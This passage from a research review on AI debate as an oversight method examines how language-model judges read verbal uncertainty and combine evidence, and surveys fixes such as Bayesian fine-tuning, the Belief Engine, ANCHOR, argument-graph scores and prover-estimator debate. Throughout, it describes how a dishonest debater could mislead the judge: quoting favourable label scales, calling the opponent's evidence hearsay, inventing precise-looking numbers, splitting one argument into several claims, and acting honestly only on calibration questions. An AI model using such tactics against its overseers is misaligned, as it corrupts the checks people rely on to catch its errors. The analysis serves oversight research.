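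Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase meant. The second number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 15.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 27.0 for Mistral-7B and 27.7 for Llama3-8B. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B did worse than if they had ignored the phrase and answered 50 every time, which would have given an average error of 25 points. Some small models may therefore be unable to read a debater's hedges reliably.

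When asked for an explanation, most models gave more consistent numbers for a given word, but the models disagreed more with each other, and the upward shift remained. Asking for explanations also introduced some new mistakes, such as GPT-5.4-nano sometimes reversing the scale and giving "impossible" a probability of 90%.

### When the judge's own belief changes the meaning

In a debate, words like "likely" are applied to claims that the judge may already believe or doubt. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested ten models on sentences in which a named person "believes it is likely" that something is true, varying the uncertainty phrase. The models had to estimate how probable that person considered the statement, so whether it was true should not have affected their answers.

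Whether a statement was true affected the number the models gave. Among the six models that best matched human readings, the average answer was 7.0 points lower for false statements than for true ones. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference. With 400 further statements based on school science questions, nine of the ten models again gave lower numbers for false statements, by between 5.9 and 17.3 points. The error was largest in Llama 3 70B, even though it had been one of the better models at matching human readings when the statements had no known answer.

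A debate judge can also count its prior twice this way. If it doubts a claim, it may read an expert's "possible" as a low probability, treat the expert's opinion as weak evidence, and then apply its low prior as well. People may do something similar, since Ulmer and colleagues describe experiments in which the same phrase suggested a higher probability for common events than for rare ones.

The models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier. Petridis and colleagues tested newer models but left out the statements to isolate the meaning of the words, so their results neither confirm nor overturn the finding. In 2026 experiments by Zahraei and colleagues, models rated bare assertions as more persuasive when they agreed with the claim, which suggests that newer models still have a related problem.

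### Likelihood ratios and their labels

A judge that reads each phrase correctly can still go wrong when it compares the probability of the finding if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false. The ratio of the two is most sensitive to small errors when the second probability is very low. For example, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.003 give a likelihood ratio of 300. If the judge rounds 0.003 to zero, the ratio becomes infinite, and no finite amount of opposing evidence can change the result.

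Language models do report such zeros. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* describes a repeat of a psychology experiment in which 99.0% of the likelihood ratios from GPT-4o and 95.6% of those from Claude were infinite. A zero might be a fair answer if the evidence nearly settles the question. In a debate, though, a judge that answered this way and followed its own numbers would disregard everything after the first finding. Words have an advantage here because "very unlikely" leaves the alternative possible.

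Forensic experts sometimes describe the likelihood ratio in words instead of giving the two probabilities that form it. *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, published by the National Association of Science Writers, describes a scale on which a ratio of 4.5 is "weak or limited" evidence, 450 is "moderately strong" and 495,000 is "very strong". The label "weak or limited" is misleading for anyone who starts from even odds, because a ratio of 4.5 should raise their probability from 0.50 to 0.82.

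Other scales use the same words for very different ratios. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* cites a statistical scale that calls ratios between 30 and 100 "very strong". Evidence rated only "moderately strong" on the forensic scale would have a higher ratio. The article also finds that the ratios measured for facial identification are modest compared with the labels in published scales. A debater can quote whichever scale gives its evidence the strongest label, and the judge will not notice unless someone gives the number.

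### When weak support counts against a claim

A verbal label can even shift people's beliefs in the wrong direction. In *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) gave students and online participants a summary of a theft trial with testimony from a forensic expert. They varied the strength of the evidence and whether the expert gave the likelihood ratio as a number or in words. The first experiment had 494 participants and used only evidence of guilt. The second had 411 and added evidence of innocence.

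Numbers and words generally produced similar changes in belief, and both changes were much smaller than Bayes' rule required. The exception was weak evidence of guilt, which tended to make participants less confident that the defendant was guilty. Martire and colleagues call this the weak evidence effect. It was strongest when the expert used words, and it did not occur with evidence of innocence. In NASW's account, mock jurors who saw the ratio of 4.5 became slightly more confident of guilt, while those who read "weak or limited" became less confident.

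This is an error if the evidence arrived by chance. But the jurors may have considered what the prosecution would have shown if it had a better case, and Martire and colleagues think their results support this explanation. A judge in debate should sometimes reason this way too. In the earlier example, the strategic posterior was 0.16 when a debater who could show two favourable reports showed only one. However, expectations about the prosecution cannot fully explain the jurors' responses, because the number and the label described equally strong evidence and the prosecution had the same opportunity to present something better. Some jurors may have taken "weak support for guilt" to mean that guilt was improbable.

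Wording may also matter less when people have more to read. According to *Current state*, a 2026 review of how experts assess DNA evidence, Bali and Martire gave lay readers an entire expert report and found that the format of the conclusion made no significant difference. This conflicts with earlier studies, which mostly used short extracts. A full debate is more like a full report than an extract, so the short trial summaries may overstate how much a single label would matter to a debate's judge.

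Language models show a similar pattern when they combine evidence. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, the probability that a model would convict fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Under Bayes' rule, it should have risen if both items pointed towards guilt. For example, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9:1 would raise an even prior to 0.90, and a further item with a ratio of 1.5:1 should raise it to 0.93. A judge that averaged the two shifts in log-odds instead of adding them would end at 0.79.

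We can't tell whether the models were averaging the evidence, giving too much weight to the latest item or inferring that the prosecution had run out of good evidence. Any of these would give a debater a reason to leave out weak but genuine support. Omissions would then be harder to interpret, because a sceptical judge assumes that a debater hides only unfavourable evidence.

### Calculating from words

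*QUITE* (Schrader, Lange and colleagues, 2024) compares the two formats on the same problems. It describes 30 small Bayesian networks, from fields such as medicine and car insurance, once with percentages and once with phrases that people associate with those percentages. For example, 2% became "almost no chance". In 10% of cases, the second-closest phrase was used to imitate differences between speakers.

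Every model had more trouble parsing the worded version. Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable, because the same phrase can describe several percentages, and even an exact reasoner cannot tell which one the writer started from. A low score on the worded version therefore does not prove poor reasoning.

The language models also failed on questions that required inferring a cause from an observed effect, even when they worked step by step. A debate judge has to reason in this direction when it infers from the evidence whether a claim is true. Schrader and colleagues did better with a system that translated the text into a small probability program and ran it. Since then, Filbry and colleagues have found that newer models with reasoning can compute simple posteriors almost exactly from explicit likelihoods. For those models, misreading the words is probably a bigger risk than miscalculating.

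### Slanted phrases and false precision

A debater's choice of words can change a judge's decision without changing the probability the judge would assign. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it had "some possibility" of being effective as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", even though a separate group had assigned the two phrases the same probability. "Some possibility" directs attention to success, while "quite uncertain" directs it to failure. A test that only measures the probability people assign to each phrase would miss this effect.

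Debaters may also gain from choosing between a phrase and its opposite. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, the numbers people gave them would add up to 100. In the human benchmark they add up to 85. If people read "likely" as 70 and "unlikely" as 15, for example, then "likely to succeed" means a 70% chance of success and "unlikely to fail" means 85%, so a debater can raise the judge's estimate by 15 points by choosing the second phrase. For the models that Petridis and colleagues tested, the sum differed from 100 by only about 4 points for this pair and 9 for "probable" and "improbable". The models may be harder to mislead in this way than people, although the study did not test full sentences.

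The source that a debater gives for a fact also affects how far a model updates on it. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a short description, a hypothesis about it and a new sentence that made the hypothesis either more or less likely. The prompt introduced the new sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Across 15 models and settings, including recent ones such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models' probabilities moved in the right direction by 16 to 29 points on average. In 13 of the 15, they moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less with the "Someone said that" wording.

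It is reasonable for models to move less on an anonymous report than on an established fact, since the report is weaker evidence. Jhang had no exact posteriors and does not claim that the models moved too much or too little. In many of the tests, however, the "someone said" version also made models more likely to move in the wrong direction. Moving that way would be correct only if people said such things more often when they were false than when they were true. A debater could exploit the difference by stating its own evidence as fact and describing its opponent's as hearsay, unless the opponent can show that both have equally good sources.

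Numbers leave much less room for interpretation than words do. Wintle and colleagues found that people's readings of a phrase overlapped with the official range by 32% on average when they saw only the phrase, and by 66% when the range appeared in brackets after it. A link to a table of definitions raised the overlap only to 39%, and about half of the participants offered the link never opened it. In 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, most participants preferred numbers, either alone or with words.

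A number can look more exact than the knowledge behind it. Ulmer and colleagues point out that speakers often round to multiples of five, and that a figure from a machine can suggest false precision. Small errors in the numbers compound when the judge combines several findings. If a debater gives 0.70 and 0.30 for each of three findings, the posterior is 0.93. If the true values are 0.65 and 0.35, it is 0.86, and if they are 0.75 and 0.25, it is 0.96.

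A dishonest debater can also make up a number, and the judge may mistake "73%" for a measurement, whereas "likely" is clearly an estimate. An opponent can dispute a number more easily than a vague word, by asking where it came from and what would follow if it were lower, but this helps only if there is some data behind the number. For most arguments about a story, a policy or a piece of research, nobody has measured how often such evidence occurs when the claim is false, so the debaters would be arguing over estimates that the judge cannot check.

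## Ways to correct the judge's update

Supporters of debate expect an opponent to correct the judge's errors, and critics expect a dishonest debater to exploit them. A third position is that nobody should rely on the judge's own update. Developers could train the judge to update correctly, have a separate program combine its estimates, or change the debate so that one side has to state probabilities. All three methods still depend on someone's estimate of each argument's strength.

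### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian reasoner

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models on a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and then learned which the user preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the model had to infer from the user's choices how much each mattered. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without such training often rely on simple rules, such as assuming everyone wants the cheapest option.

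The task has an exact answer because there are only 624 possible sets of preferences. The teacher, a program called the Bayesian Assistant, starts with all of them equally likely. When the user picks a flight, the program rules out every set of preferences that would have led to a different choice and divides the probability equally among the rest. The researchers trained language models to reproduce the program's recommendations. For comparison, they trained other copies on the user's actual choices, which are always correct.

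The table shows how often each model picked the user's preferred flight after one round and after five. Guessing would score 33%.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

The Bayesian Assistant rose from 58% to 81%, and human participants from 39% to 47%. The untrained models learned almost nothing after the first round, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor a purely numerical description of the flights helped them much.

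Training on the program's guesses worked better than training on the correct answers, although many of the guesses were wrong. One likely reason is that after a single round the evidence doesn't determine the correct answer. Training on correct answers then rewards a model for guesses the evidence didn't support, whereas the program's recommendation always follows from the evidence so far.

The improvement carried over to recommending hotels and to a shopping task with real products, for which an exact Bayesian program would be very hard to write. This matters for debate because nobody can write an exact program for most arguments. But in all three tasks the model works out what a user wants, and the user has no reason to mislead it. A teacher for debate judges would have to calculate the strategic posterior. For example, if a debater showed its best two reports out of four, the teacher should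 answer 0.72 instead of 0.84. The image classifiers that learned from pixels chosen by players were trained in a similar way, but their training required the correct answer to every example.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined what the trained models had learned, working mainly with Gemma 2 9B. The version trained on the Bayesian Assistant matched that program's recommendations 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. Changing the order of the evidence made no significant difference to either version, which is encouraging because some untrained models weigh the latest coin flip heavily.

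They also estimated each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity and put those beliefs into the exact formula for choosing a flight. For the model trained on the Bayesian Assistant, this raised agreement only from 84% to 86%, so the model was already using its beliefs almost fully, and most of its remaining error came from the beliefs themselves. For the other model, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so its choices had not reflected all the useful information it had.

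Two of the remaining faults would matter in a judge. The model put more probability on its preferred option than the program did, and it made more mistakes when the options were nearly equal. A small systematic error is most likely to change a debate's verdict when the case is close. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the model is "not a genuine Bayesian decision maker". They tested it only on the flight task.

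The choice of teacher is another risk. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) reports that one of its teachers, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, succeeded in only 0.2% of episodes in a task about identifying a hidden circuit. Yet the students that imitated it had the lowest prediction errors of any students, because its behaviour was so predictable. A low error during training therefore doesn't show that a judge has learned to update correctly, since it may have learned to copy a bad teacher accurately.

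### The Belief Engine

A developer can use a fixed formula to compute the update instead of training the judge to do it. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, describe a system in which a language model reads the arguments and such a formula turns them into a belief. They built it to simulate people in discussions, but the same design could be used for a debate judge.

The language model first splits each message into separate claims and marks each one as for or against the proposition. A second model gives each claim a strength *s* between 0 and 1, based on how people rated the quality of similar arguments. If two claims on the same side are worded very similarly, only the stronger one counts. The formula then adds everything up. When the starting point is a stated opinion, it is:

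log-odds = a × prior log-odds + sum of ln(1 + u × s) for claims in favour − sum of ln(1 + u × s) for claims against

The setting *a*, called anchoring, controls how much the prior counts. The setting *u*, called uptake, controls how much the new arguments count.

Suppose the prior probability is 0.20, or −1.39 in log-odds. One argument in favour has a strength of 0.8 and one argument against has a strength of 0.3. With both settings at 1, the arguments contribute ln 1.8 − ln 1.3 = 0.59 − 0.26 = 0.33. Adding this to the prior log-odds gives −1.06, a probability of 0.26.

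| Anchoring | Uptake | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.06 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −1.22 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.11 | 0.47 |

The formula matches Bayes' rule for independent evidence only if anchoring is 1 and *u* × *s* equals the likelihood ratio minus 1. But a rating of argument quality is not a likelihood ratio. If uptake is at most 1, the formula cannot give any single argument a likelihood ratio above 2:1, however decisive the argument is. One piece of evidence that favors a claim 4:1 and another that counts against it 2:1 should together move an even prior to 0.67. In the Belief Engine, each could receive a strength of at most 1, and at that strength they would cancel, leaving the probability at 0.50.

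The rule for similar claims only partly corrects double counting, because it compares the wording of claims rather than their sources. It would count two newspaper articles separately if they repeated one report in different words, and would count two independent witnesses only once if they used the same words.

The settings control the outcome as intended. In simulated debates about compulsory voting, agents based on GPT-4o-mini all started strongly in favour and faced the same kind of opponent. Those with an uptake of 0.2 ended at a probability of about 0.9, and those with an uptake of 1 ended at about 0.25.

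Yang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the opinion changes of 2,495 people in real discussions. On a scale from −1 to 1, the typical error in predicting a person's final opinion was 0.466, compared with 0.489 when assuming nobody changed their mind. Among people who had moved in the direction of the evidence, the error fell from 0.718 to 0.395, but they could identify that group only after seeing the final opinions. Neither test compares the Belief Engine with an exact posterior, and a formula that reproduces how people change their minds will also reproduce their mistakes.

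### ANCHOR

Qiu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, ask a language model for probabilities directly. Their system has the model write many sentences for and against two possible outcomes, and extracts from them a list of factors that might matter. When a new case arrives, it finds the factors that apply. For each one, the model estimates φ, the probability of the first outcome given that factor alone. The simpler of two calculations then multiplies the odds:

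odds of the first outcome = product of φ / (1 − φ) over all the factors that apply

If two factors have φ = 0.8 and φ = 0.4, the odds are 4 × 0.67 = 2.67, a probability of 0.73.

This calculation assumes that the factors are independent and that the model started from an even prior when it estimated each φ. The second assumption is easy to violate. If the model's prior for the first outcome is 0.8 and three irrelevant factors apply, it might answer 0.8 for each, because none of them changes its estimate. The formula would multiply the odds, 4 × 4 × 4, and return a probability of 0.98. This counts the prior three times, and every further irrelevant factor would add to the error.

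The other calculation uses a Bayesian network to relax the first assumption. The language model groups related factors under a hidden cause, much as two newspaper articles may draw on the same unseen report. A program then sums over the possible values of that cause. ANCHOR averages the results of the two calculations.

The researchers tested ANCHOR by showing it two pieces of information and asking which one supported an outcome more strongly, or whether they supported it equally. Using Qwen2.5-72B, ANCHOR scored 0.606, while the same model scored 0.470 when it just stated probabilities. Guessing would score 0.333. ANCHOR did less well at fact-checking, with a balanced accuracy of 0.726 on claims about COVID-19 but only 0.564 on a set of news summaries, where guessing would score 0.5. These tests use human judgements and correct labels, so they don't measure how close ANCHOR's probabilities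 are to exact posteriors.

Removing the network lowered the score on the comparison test by 0.090 for the 72B model but by only 0.014 for a 32B model. Qiu, Luo and colleagues warn that the network may contain relationships that the language model invented, and that an adversary could lead the system to match a case to the wrong factors. ANCHOR also returns "unknown" much less often than an earlier system did, which could be a disadvantage in a debate with little real evidence.

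### Scores from argument graphs

Some systems, such as QuAD, calculate a score for the main claim from a graph of supporting and attacking arguments. These scores lie between 0 and 1 and look like probabilities, but they are not posteriors, because no single likelihood ratio can account for how the same argument changes different starting scores. In both QuAD and DF-QuAD, a common variant, a single supporting argument with a strength of 0.4 raises a starting score of 0.50 to 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70, as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7:3 should. The same argument raises a starting score of 0.20 to 0.52, whereas that evidence should raise a probability of 0.20 only to 0.37.

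*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) compared several methods on 2,186 questions from six collections of debates and discussions. In ArgLLM, a language model writes its own arguments for and against a claim, rates them, and calculates a graph score. The paper's own method, Qnt-Arg, instead builds arguments from what each speaker said and takes its starting score from a decision model, which returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers.

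| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM | 64.6% |
| Language model answers directly | 74.4% |
| Qnt-Arg with a starting score of 0.5 | 74.8% |
| Language model reads Qnt-Arg's graph and decides | 75.1% |
| Decision model answers directly | 77.0% |
| Qnt-Arg | 78.4% |

A graph can therefore make a judge much worse, as ArgLLM did, or slightly better. Calculating the score from the graph worked better than giving the same graph to a language model, which supports calculating the final score instead of leaving it to the judge. But Qnt-Arg was only 1.4 points better than the decision model that supplied its starting score. When that model was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

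A bigger problem with using these results to choose a judge is that most of the correct answers record who won a debate, whether somebody changed their mind or how a court ruled, rather than whether a claim was true. A method could score well by predicting which side would be more persuasive, but a judge of AI debate should not reward persuasiveness.

In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) agree that a graph score is "a margin, not a probability". They calculate a posterior for groups of models that propose answers, challenge each other and concede. Their formula uses only which answer each model backs, not what it says, and weights each model by how often it has been right before. In the simplest case, a model that is right 80% of the time adds ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to the log-odds of its answer, and one that is right 20% of the time subtracts 1.39, so even a persuasive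 model helps the group find the right answer if it is reliably wrong.

This could make a panel of judges better calibrated, but it cannot replace the judge in a debate with assigned sides. Each debater argues for the answer it is assigned, so it is right half the time and its weight is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The method also needs questions with known answers to measure reliability, though about 25 were enough in the experiments. A model that behaves honestly on those questions and dishonestly afterwards is still treated as reliable until someone measures it again.

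### Prover-estimator debate

In the prover-estimator debate procedure of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, the estimator gives a probability to each part of the prover's claim. The prover then picks the part where it rates the estimator's probability as least accurate, and the two repeat the process on that part until they reach something simple enough for a judge to check.

The aim is to stop a dishonest debater from hiding one flaw in a long argument. If the estimator suspects a flaw in a 100-step argument but can't find it, it can give each step a probability of 0.99. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has a probability of only 0.37. The prover gains little by picking a true step, since 0.99 is almost right, and picking the false one would expose the flaw.

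However, a sound argument of 100 steps would also get 0.37. The theory therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the parts do not greatly change the probability of the whole. An honest prover has to find a stable argument, and some true claims may not have one.

Guan and Hou tried the procedure with Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on questions about long texts. They trained the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the verdicts of a stronger model, which checked the final claims. They trained the prover with reinforcement learning to expose the estimator's mistakes and reach correct answers.

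Neither side learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate after training, the prover's smaller claims were barely related to the claims they came from, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 even though it had the text. The stronger model's verdicts were also inconsistent, which made the rewards noisy.

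Guan and Hou conclude that the right incentives do not guarantee that models will learn the right behaviour, and they consider the failure structural rather than a result of using small models. Their measurements allow a simpler explanation. The smallest prover's behaviour hardly changed during training, so it had not learned to exploit the incentives, good or bad. The debates were also short, and none contained a deliberately hidden flaw. The experiment shows that the procedure is hard to train with small models, but it did not test whether the procedure works against the arguments it was designed to counter. Guan and Hou say that their results do not refute the theory.

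### Debaters influence the inputs too

Calculating the posterior outside the judge moves the error into the calculation's inputs, which debaters can influence. Suppose each side in a debate has one argument with a strength of 0.8, and the Belief Engine starts from an even prior with an uptake of 1. The arguments cancel and the probability is 0.50. If one debater presents its argument as three claims with sufficiently different wording, and each gets a strength of 0.8, the probability rises to 0.76 even though the debater has added no evidence.

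This objection is stronger for newer models. In the protein test by Filbry and colleagues, models with reasoning got the arithmetic almost exactly right, so an external program would correct a step they need little help with. Rating the strength of an argument is harder, and the judge's prior beliefs, the debater's style and vague wording can all affect the rating.

The best reply is that people can inspect and challenge each stated input. An opponent who sees the same argument entered three times can ask the judge to remove two of the entries, and everyone can see the probability return to 0.50. If a judge reads the whole debate and gives only a probability of 0.76, the opponent can't tell what to dispute.

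In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the question was whether the side in favour of allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport had won over more of the audience. The correct answer was yes. The decision model gave this a probability of 0.385, and Qnt-Arg's graph raised the score to 0.526. When the researchers removed the effect of two rebuttals, the score fell to 0.492, which would have changed the verdict, so they could identify those two arguments as decisive. A debater could therefore change a close verdict like this one just by weakening the ratings of the two rebuttals.

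Somebody also has to settle each challenge, and it may be the same judge, with the same prior beliefs, although deciding whether an argument deserves 0.8 or 0.6 is a smaller task than judging the whole debate. In a long argument, errors too small to notice individually may still change the result, as in Barnes and Christiano's example with around 30 claims.

Inspecting the inputs is least useful for evidence that neither side has shown, because that evidence is not among them. ANCHOR leaves out any factor that nobody has observed, so it calculates something like the naive posterior. If a debater showed two favourable reports out of four and the model correctly rated each at 0.7, ANCHOR's simpler formula would return 0.84 under any disclosure rule. A program could include the disclosure rule as another stated input, which the opponent could then dispute. The result would range from 0.50 to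 0.84, depending on which of the three rules the judge accepted.
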